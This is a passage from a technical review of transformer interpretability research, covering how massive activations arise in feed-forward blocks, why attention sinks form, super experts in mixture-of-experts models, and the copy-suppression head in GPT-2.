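Most channels have no strongly preferred direction. In LLaMA2-7B's spike channels, the symmetric part of $U_k$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda$ that is far larger than the rest, so a single direction $s$ accounts for nearly all the amplification. The normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, then

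$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta .$$

(The paper's own last step has $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ in place of $d\cos^2\theta$, apparently because a square went missing.)

With 4,096 channels, a vector in a random direction has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096, so its output is about $\lambda$. A vector with a cosine of 0.9 gives $0.81 \times 4{,}096\,\lambda$, or about 3,318 times as much. The block can therefore produce ordinary values for most tokens and an enormous value for one whose vector lines up with $s$.

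The spike channels in a model share almost the same direction $s$, which is why they all spike at the same tokens and the ratios between their values stay nearly fixed.

*House of Cards* (2024) had already traced massive activations to the neurons' values inside a feed-forward block, but they can arise without one. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs, the largest activation was 3,818 with the Llama block, 3,369 with an older ungated block, 688 with a purely linear one, and 637 in a model made only of attention layers. In the linear and attention-only models, the values built up gradually over several layers, without the sudden jump that the quadratic amplifier explains in Llama models.

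### Why the first token lines up

Almost any token develops massive activations if it comes first. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues put each token in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, 99.65% developed them. In the other six models they tested, the share was at least 98%. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so at later positions.

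Because the first token can attend only to itself, the attention block multiplies that token's normalised vector by a fixed matrix. Training can shape this matrix so that it turns nearly any first token's vector towards $s$. At later positions, the output is much less predictable because it also depends on earlier tokens.

The vectors for full stops and line breaks come to point in the same direction through a similar process. Their embeddings line up with the learned gains in the early normalisation steps, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large. In many early heads, such a token then attends mainly to itself, so the attention block processes it much like a first token.

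Delimiters may partly substitute for a missing start token. *House of Cards* reports that adding a special start-of-text token gave that token massive activations and removed them from the first delimiter. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that delimiters are convenient because they carry little meaning, so the model loses little by overwriting them. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it seems plausible, and in Mixtral the activations also appear at other words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

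### Persistence and late cancellation

Once an early block has written a massive activation, the activation stays in the residual stream because the middle blocks barely change it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the values these blocks add to the same channels are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A value of 2,500 would typically change by 2.5 to 25 at each block.

Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks write values of about the same size but the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31. These late blocks contain the same kind of amplifier. Separate weights therefore create and remove the values, so deleting a late block could leave a massive activation in the final output.

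*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sequence in Qwen3-4B. Its massive activations first appear in layer 7, where the normalisation step before the feed-forward block has large gains in channels where the first token is also strong. The block therefore receives a larger input for the first token, and then does most of the amplifying itself. From that layer on, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input tested. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a special start token, so this similarity can't simply come from every text beginning the same way.

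### Can one channel trigger the spike?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, questioned the quadratic account's assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for spike tokens. They compared the gate's values before and after SiLU, using cosine similarity and the ratio of the vectors' lengths. Both should be close to 1 if the assumption holds.

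| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues consider the assumption approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B, the model Shangwen Sun and colleagues used for their main derivation. But both scores cover all the neurons in the block, so they could be low because SiLU switches off thousands of irrelevant neurons, even if it leaves the few that create the spike almost unchanged. The low scores therefore show that the general assumption fails, but they don't show that the squaring fails in those few neurons.

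Their own explanation also involves squaring, and starts from a single input channel. They fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of random tokens and looked at the input to the feed-forward block that creates the spike. In one example, channel 894, which they call the gating channel, had a value of 8.8 at the first token, and no other channel exceeded 2. At the other four tokens, it was between −0.8 and 1.1.

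To see why it matters, suppose that channel $c$ has the value $x$ and everything else stays fixed. As $x$ grows, neuron $j$'s two inputs approach $x\,g_{jc}$ and $x\,u_{jc}$, where $g_{jc}$ and $u_{jc}$ are its weights for that channel. SiLU passes the first if $g_{jc}$ is positive and blocks it if $g_{jc}$ is negative. The block's whole output therefore approaches

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\, g_{jc}>0} g_{jc}\,u_{jc}\,w_j ,$$

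where $w_j$ is the column of down-projection weights that belongs to neuron $j$. This formula holds for any input channel. Channel 894 is unusual because one neuron, number 1,417, dominates the sum almost completely. The large weights in that neuron's column are concentrated in the few channels that show massive activations, so the output has the same pattern.

Mao and colleagues tested the idea with random input vectors. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest value in a vector to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or 1,742. Since the vectors did not come from text, the effect must come from the weights. They also identified a gating channel in five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters. In some of these models, the channel's value has to be strongly negative to produce massive activations.

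Neuron 7,890 is one of two dominant neurons in LLaMA-2-7B. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in this model connects that neuron to channel 2,533, where Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found a massive activation. Three groups agree despite starting from different places (the activations, the spikes around the down-projection, and the input channels), which is strong evidence for the mechanism in this model.

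The evidence that a single channel controls the spike is weaker. Mao and colleagues changed channel 894 at the first token of real sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer, since massive activations usually attract attention. The token's share was normally 89%. It stayed near that level down to a channel value of −2.5 and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 or below. If the channel alone controlled the spike, setting it to zero, a value typical of other tokens, should have reduced the first token's share, but it didn't. The paper shows the block's output only at +25 and −25, so it's unclear whether the massive activation was still present at zero.

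The trigger may be a direction, as Shangwen Sun and colleagues proposed, and channel 894 may be only its largest part. The first token's other channels could then cause the spike on their own until channel 894 became negative enough to cancel them. But squaring alone can't explain the whole result, because a pure square would produce a spike at both −25 and +25. SiLU blocks negative values, which explains why the spike disappears at −25, so the two accounts seem complementary.

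The gating channels are another reason to suspect that ranking weights by size missed some critical ones. Mao and colleagues found a block that creates massive activations in each of two models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. LLaMA-3.2-1B and an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-1.5B were among the models where Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the obvious candidates for super weights are the largest down-projection weights of neuron 1,417. Neither group reports deleting them, so it is unknown whether the model has a super weight.

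### Growth during training and other designs

Massive activations develop during training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked them in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. By the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model, 2,350 times in one with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 times in the largest. The smallest model also has a few dominant values in fixed channels, though they are too small to count as massive under the usual definition.

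In the middle layers, the ratio kept rising throughout training, but more and more slowly. In the first and last few layers, it often peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then declined. A single formula fitted these curves, explaining 98.4% of the variance on average. But the formula has five adjustable parameters for each layer and no theory behind it, so it doesn't explain why the ratio grows.

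The size of the activations is a poor indicator of the model's quality. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues switched off weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity became slightly worse. Training on twice as much text reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5.

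*Mind the Spike* (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text, most of which start from an existing language model. In ten of these models, but not in another fifteen, some image tokens set off the amplifier already present in the language model and so acquired massive activations in the same channels.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which uses less compute. When ordinary attention layers are rare, massive activations appear just before each one and fade afterwards. As ordinary layers become more frequent, these spikes merge into something like the long plateau in a standard transformer. The spikes seem to be linked to ordinary attention, not just to a model's depth.

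### Super experts

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether massive activations in these models come from many experts together or from a few in particular.

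In Qwen3-30B-A3B, massive activations come from three of the 6,144 experts, one in each of three consecutive early layers. Su and colleagues call these "super experts". The largest outputs of the three were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert's output exceeded 64. Removing one super expert eliminated its layer's contribution to the massive activations, and removing all three eliminated the activations completely. The same three experts were the super experts in both the base model and the version trained further, and across several kinds of text, including mathematics and code.

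| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 70.22% | 55.00% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 60.27% | 43.90% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 67.84% | 49.38% |

Removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference in any of the three models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, perplexity averaged 8.71 over five such tests. The damage from removing the super experts varied by task. In the same model, accuracy fell only from 79.50% to 76.05% on ARC-Easy, but from 89.61% to 42.38% on school mathematics problems.

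The contrast is even greater in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Removing ten of its 15,677 experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its score on Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. Its scores on two recent mathematics competitions and a programming test fell to zero. Removing experts at random had almost no effect on any of these scores.

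In OLMo-7B, perplexity became much worse, yet the model could still answer many multiple-choice questions. In DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, perplexity does not reflect most of the damage. This is probably because perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, always after correct text, whereas a reasoning model has to build on thousands of tokens it generated itself. If it made a serious error on one token in 1,000, it would complete a 5,000-token solution without such an error less than 1% of the time.

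These experiments remove whole experts, so the models lose everything those experts do along with the massive activations. The random controls show that most experts are dispensable, but a super expert could also have a role besides producing massive activations. Researchers could test this by removing the super experts and restoring the usual massive activations by hand, as Yu and colleagues did for a single weight in Llama-7B.

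## What are massive activations and attention sinks for?

Attention sinks probably exist so that a head can add almost nothing when there is nothing useful to attend to, and massive activations are one way for a model to create these sinks. This explains the sinks better than the size of the activations. Models with a different design can work without massive activations, and some can work without most of their sinks, with little or no increase in perplexity.

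Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023, while trying to make language models handle endless streams of text. A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones would stop the cache from growing. But perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the cache no longer held the first few tokens, as Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Permanently keeping the first four tokens solved the problem, although they carry almost no meaning. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the first token, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025).

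### How a spike token attracts attention

The tokens that carry massive activations are usually also attention sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trace the connection to normalisation, which gives all the tokens with massive activations nearly the same vector. In LLaMA2-7B, this vector has values of about 55 and −32 in the two channels with massive activations and values near zero elsewhere.

A head's key matrix then turns this vector into a key. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the matrix that belong to the two spike channels, the key is

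$$k \approx 55\,w_a - 32\,w_b .$$

Everything on the right is fixed once training ends, so the key is nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries of most tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. If this key gets a score of 8 and those of 99 other tokens each get 0, softmax gives its token $e^8/(e^8+99)$, or about 97% of the attention. No sink forms in heads where the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys.

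The direction of the first token's key matters more than its length in attracting attention. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token in Llama 3 8B has a far longer residual vector than other tokens but a shorter key and value. They compare the first key to a bias that stores surplus attention without adding much to the head's output.

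Heads also need enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured the sink ratio, the share of heads that on average give a sink more than a set fraction of their attention. It rose from 4.1% in a model with 8-dimensional heads to 46.0% in one with 128-dimensional heads. The model with small heads also performed worse, but the ratio still rose from 11.0% to 46.0% when the researchers kept the heads' total size constant.

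### A constant for heads with nothing to add

Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, since replacing them with their means did not harm the model. If this is right, a model with an explicit bias should work without them. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI that adds a learned term to the denominator of softmax, so the attention weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. GPT-OSS has neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens. This is not a controlled comparison, because GPT-OSS differs from other models in many ways. But Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work, including Mingjie Sun's, in which a learnable bias also made sinks disappear.

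Describing the activation as a bias doesn't explain what the model uses it for. The leading explanation is that it lets an attention head do nothing. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes heads that work on some kinds of text but attend mostly to a sink token on others. One head in Llama 2 7B spreads its attention over many tokens on code, but puts nearly all of it on the first token on Wikipedia text. The same pattern appeared in transformers with one to three layers trained on a toy task, where the sinks and the related extreme values reinforced one another during training.

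Barbero and colleagues found an even simpler head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

These examples are mostly observations of attention patterns in particular heads. They don't show that a head needs a sink to stay inactive, or that the sink needs a massive activation.

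### When softmax has to form a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force softmax attention to form a sink. The proof uses a task in which a head must compute an average at a trigger token and output zero at every other token.

Each input has at least four tokens, and each token is a vector with at least five coordinates. Three of these mark whether the token is the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density, except that the start token's content is always zero. The trigger appears at a random position $j$ after the start. The required output is

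$$y^{(j)}=\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x^{(k)}, \qquad y^{(i)}=0 \ \text{ for } i\neq j .$$

The one-layer theorem holds for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero. For each pair, there is an error level $\eta>0$ such that every one-layer softmax model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ forms a sink. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model gives the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at every position except the trigger.

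At an ordinary position, the attention weights must sum to one, but the output must be zero. The model can satisfy both constraints by attending to the start token, whose value must be about zero because it can attend only to itself and must also output zero. Attending to ordinary tokens can't reliably produce a zero output. Their values can't be zero, because the model uses them to compute the average at the trigger, and they can't be relied on to cancel, because their content is random.

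The result for several layers is weaker. It applies to models that stack attention layers with no feed-forward blocks, on inputs whose trigger is at position 3 or later. If the error is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, in some layer an ordinary position gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to the start token. The result doesn't identify which layer, and Ran-Milo found heads with no sink in a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer.

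The argument depends on softmax. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start token at ordinary positions. Trained ReLU models also solved it without sinks. Gu and colleagues also found no sinks in language models with up to a billion parameters when they replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights also don't have to sum to one.

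The proof applies to a task that requires an output of almost exactly zero. Text prediction is less strict, because later components can cancel a small unwanted output. The proof also doesn't show that sinks need massive activations, since a sink can form in this task even though the start token has one coordinate equal to 1 and zeros everywhere else.

### Sinks and massive activations come apart

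Shangwen Sun and colleagues also tested this separation in language with their 7-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the standard Llama recipe at a time.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block ("sandwich") | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
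| Sandwich, with QKNorm in place of normalising the whole input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

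QKNorm normalises only the queries and keys. Combining it with sandwich normalisation removed massive activations almost completely but left sinks nearly as common as before. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel can't shrink the others. The model trained with it still used the first token as a sink, through some other mechanism. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for sinks, though they help create sinks in the standard design.

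The gates are the best evidence that sinks let heads do nothing. A gate multiplies the attention output $o_t$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token's current vector $\tilde h_t$:

$$o'_t=\sigma(W_g\tilde h_t)\odot o_t .$$

With a gate that depends on the input, a head can switch itself off without directing its attention to any particular token, and most of the sinks disappear. A fixed gate, which multiplies by the same numbers for every input, doesn't have this effect. This qualifies the idea that massive activations are simply a bias. The sink's key is nearly constant, but each token's query determines how much attention the sink gets from that token, so the model can use the sink as a switch.

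An earlier paper, which shares several authors with *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, introduced this form of gating at larger scale in 2025. According to Rizwan and colleagues, its 15-billion-parameter model without gating gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Gating reduced the average to 4.8% and the mean largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. When the context was extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model also scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context skills, compared with 31.7 without gating.

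When all heads shared a single gate score, the activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Shangwen Sun and colleagues got a similar result with one gate per token, which left a sink ratio of 31.2% and a largest activation of 316. The sinks probably remained because a shared gate can't switch off one head while leaving another on.

Rizwan and colleagues didn't reproduce the effect of gating, but their models had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence against it. Production models now use the gate, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3's developers have reported benchmark scores for contexts of a million tokens, but not how much attention the first token receives.

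Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained the model in the last row of the table without counting its errors on the first 1,023 positions, so training did not reward good predictions from a short context. The sink ratio collapsed, while the largest activation grew to eleven times its usual size. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. Some of the sinks may have moved instead of disappearing, since the sink ratio counts only sinks at a chosen position, and Gu and colleagues found that the choice of loss can shift a sink away from the first token. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with any account in which massive activations exist only to create sinks.

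### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks benefit the model as a whole. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors alike. Suppose two tokens hold the values 0 and 8, and each layer replaces the second with the average of the two. The second becomes 4, then 2, then 1, approaching the first. In a real transformer, the residual stream slows this convergence, and a head that attends to a sink slows it further.

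They support this with a bound on how far a small change to token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L\sum_{\text{paths}}\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{i,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_1,k_2}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{k_{L-1},j} .$$

The sum covers every route from $i$ to $j$ through other tokens, $\bar\alpha$ combines the attention of all heads at each step (with an allowance for the residual stream), and $C$ is an upper bound on how much any layer can amplify a change. Attention on a sink leaves less for ordinary tokens, which makes the products of $\bar\alpha$ along these routes smaller. But the whole expression is only an upper bound, and a model without sinks could stay well below it for other reasons.

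Their main experiment changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the start token. But removing this token may break the model. In the 120-million-parameter models they trained with a start token always in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which is a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. If Gemma depends on its start token in the same way, the wider spread might be a symptom of general damage.

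However, a model doesn't need a special start token to form a sink. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without always putting a start token first, 65% of heads used whatever token came first as a sink. Adding a start token later made almost no difference to the loss.

The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46.0% with 8 billion parameters, 73.5% with 70 billion and 78.3% with 405 billion. This fits the prediction, although larger models differ in other ways besides their tendency to mix. In the experiments by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, doubling the training data alone also raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%.

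Studies disagree on whether training with longer contexts produces more sinks. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token contexts, and progressively more with longer ones. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found a sink ratio of 42.1% with contexts of up to 256 tokens, 46.3% with 1,024 and 46.0% with 4,096. Barbero's small models were trained on only 5 billion tokens, so those with short contexts may not have trained for long enough to form sinks. But short training wouldn't explain why sinks became rare when the loss covered only distant positions. If long contexts cause harmful mixing, models trained with that loss should have needed sinks the most.

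*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* similarly suggests, based on models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, that models mix information broadly in early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it near the end, with massive activations controlling the middle stage. It also proves that massive activations compress the model's representations. But the compression it measures arises because one token's vector is much longer than the others. This alone doesn't show that the other tokens lose information, or that the model benefits.

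### Rescaling the other values

Qiu and colleagues argue that extreme values serve to make other values smaller. An attention sink does this in softmax, because the more attention it takes, the less remains for tokens with larger value vectors. A large channel does this in RMSNorm by increasing the divisor applied to every channel. The large channel itself contributes little afterwards, since its learned gain can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1. They apply this account both to massive activations and to channels that are large on most tokens, which they call residual sinks and which closely resemble outlier dimensions.

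They trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and either suppressed the extreme values or gave the model another way to rescale.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | Training diverged | |
| Normalisation replaced with DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
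| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping at 100 made training fail without gates, but with gated attention even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The last model, which also has a gate after each normalisation step, reached the lowest loss in this table with much smaller activations. This is good evidence that the extreme values do something in training that a gate can also do.

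But Qiu and colleagues go too far when they call rescaling by outliers essential for training. Their own gated models reduce the need for it, and DynamicTanh did no harm in experiments by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1. In Qiu and colleagues' runs, DynamicTanh increased the loss by 0.252, which makes perplexity about 29% higher. Learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues' standard rate was 0.0003, so rescaling may matter most at high learning rates.

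### Gradients at the first token

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) reverse the usual explanation. They argue that sinks cause massive activations, through the gradients that update the model during training. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient reaching the head's output at $t$, the gradient on the value of $s$ is

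$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t .$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token, the attention weights on it total 500, while those on an ordinary token total about 0.5 on average. These weights also scale the gradients passed back to each token, so if the gradients point in similar directions, their sum is much larger at the first token. Chen and Yao observed this gradient peak in Llama-style models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters.

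RMSNorm weakens the gradient that passes back through it roughly in proportion to the size of the token's vector. A vector 100 times larger than normal reduces the gradient to about a hundredth. A massive activation could therefore protect the first token from excessive updates, which would explain why training makes the activation so large even though normalisation removes most of that size before the next block uses it.

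To test this, they trained models in which each head shrinks small value vectors:

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v .$$

If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is much larger than $C$, the value barely changes. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a ninth of $C$, the value shrinks to a tenth of its original size and much less gradient flows back. Sinks tend to have small values, so this affects them most. The modified models kept their sinks, developed smaller massive activations and had slightly lower loss than the originals.

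The result fits the gradient account but doesn't establish it. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that massive activations keep the sink's own information from mixing into other tokens, and reports that removing the sink's value vector can restore sinks in a model without massive activations. If so, shrinking that vector directly would make massive activations less necessary, whatever happened to the gradients. Chen and Yao reply that the sink's values were already small, so their change barely affects the model's output. A cleaner experiment would change the gradients without changing the forward computation. The models that have few sinks but activations above 40,000 are also a problem for the gradient account, because less attention on the first token should mean a weaker gradient there and less need for protection.

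### Robustness to small changes

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that massive activations make a network more robust to small changes in its input. Suppose a neuron switches on when its total input exceeds zero, and that input is 0.2. A small change could switch it off. If a massive activation adds 50, the neuron stays on and responds to small changes in a simple, predictable way. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation keeps a layer's input away from every point where a neuron in that layer would switch on or off, if the activation dominates the input and each neuron gives it enough weight.

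To test whether large activations make a model robust to attack, researchers zeroed the largest ones and made tiny, carefully chosen changes to the model's input. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, 59.4% of predictions stayed the same under attack when no activations were zeroed. This fell to 2.0% when they zeroed the four largest activations, but only to 57.3% when they zeroed four at random. In Pythia-1.4B, robustness and large activations also appeared at around the same time in training.

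Zeroing the massive activations is a poor test of this account because it also cut the GPT model's ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, and a model this damaged may be fragile for many reasons. Replacing the activations with their means, as Mingjie Sun's group did, would show whether robustness depends on more than a constant value. The proof also leaves out attention and normalisation, and normalisation determines how much of a massive activation the next block receives.

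The activations in these experiments may not be the same phenomenon either. In the GPT and Pythia models, they occur at every token, which makes them more like outlier dimensions. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that a language model needs them at every token because it makes a prediction at each one. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only one or two tokens, so they can't protect the neurons at the other tokens in this way.

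### The sink circuit in GPT-2

How a model builds a sink is easier to establish than why. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) identify the main parts of the circuit in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This model adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query, so the score for attending to token $j$ includes

$$\Delta_j=b_Q\cdot (W_K^{\top}x_j),$$

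where $x_j$ is the token's vector and $W_K$ is the key matrix. This term is the same whichever token is attending. It is unusually large for the first token, and the cause is that token's position. Like BERT, GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, and its first feed-forward block turns the one for position 1 into massive activations in channels 138, 378 and 447, and the key matrix maps these to a key that points in nearly the same direction as $b_Q$.

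The researchers changed each part in turn on 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code. They measured, in layers 4 to 11, the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 100% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1% | 44.7% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% | 3.0% |
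| Processed position signals swapped between tokens 1 and 2 | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Raw position signals swapped at the same point | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 28.3% | 50.3% |
| All position vectors removed | 9.9% | 17.5% |
| Key weights for the three channels set to zero | 36.7% | 65.2% |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 56.3% | 100% |

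The controls make this account of the mechanism convincing. It makes no difference which word comes first, and the raw position vector matters only because the feed-forward block transforms it. Skipping every feed-forward block is a crude test, but swapping the processed signals does much less damage and supports the same conclusion. Some attention to the first token remains after most of the changes, so the circuit must have other, smaller parts.

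Ran-Milo and colleagues point to models that form attention sinks without query biases, without feed-forward blocks or without position encodings, so none of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. A method that removes sinks from GPT-2 may therefore fail on Llama, and a model designed to block one way of forming sinks may learn another. They suggest that sinks meet some common computational need, but say that their experiments don't establish what it is.

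### Which accounts are compatible?

Most accounts describe different effects of the same arrangement. A spike token provides a nearly constant key and a small value, so it works as a bias. A head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream, shrinks the contributions of other tokens and mixes less information between them. The accounts disagree about which effect causes sinks to form during training. Gating doesn't settle this, because a gate can switch off a head, rescale its output and limit mixing at the same time.

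The gradient account is also compatible with these, because it concerns how massive activations originate. A model could first develop them to control its gradients and then come to rely on the constant keys they provide. The robustness account is less closely connected to the others, and may explain outlier dimensions better than it explains massive activations.

The trained models show that a component can be critical to a model even if the task doesn't require it. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B destroys its output, yet a similar model whose largest activation is 92 predicts text about as well as one with the standard design. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the largest activation in Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention, was only 38.5.

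It is less clear that a model can do without what sinks do. Gates, learned sinks and sigmoid attention all give a head another way to contribute almost nothing. The models trained only on distant positions are a possible exception, since they had few sinks and no obvious substitute. They also had the largest activations of all, which none of these accounts explains.

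## Which important heads and neurons have been explained, and which have not?

Researchers have explained a few heads and neurons in detail, including some that at first seemed harmful or useless. Most of these have only a modest effect on the model's predictions. The neurons whose removal ruins a model's performance are less well understood, though many of them may help create massive activations.

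### A head that lowers the right answer

In the name task, the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small raise the logit of the correct name, but two other heads, called negative name-movers, lower it. Measurements of what these two heads add to the answer suggested only that they made the model worse, so it was unclear why training had kept them.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one of them, head 7 in layer 10, by studying it on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

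Suppressing the copied name looks like a mistake in the name task because that name happens to be correct, but on ordinary text, copying is often wrong. The 5% of predictions that the head improved most account for about half of its benefit. The researchers sampled these predictions, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression.

They also checked the mechanism in the weights. For 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. To test what attracts the head's attention, they gave it a query that represented a predicted token and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. The matching key scored highest for 95.72% of tokens. The match was much weaker when the query represented an input token instead. This suggests that the head isn't simply matching similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2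 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

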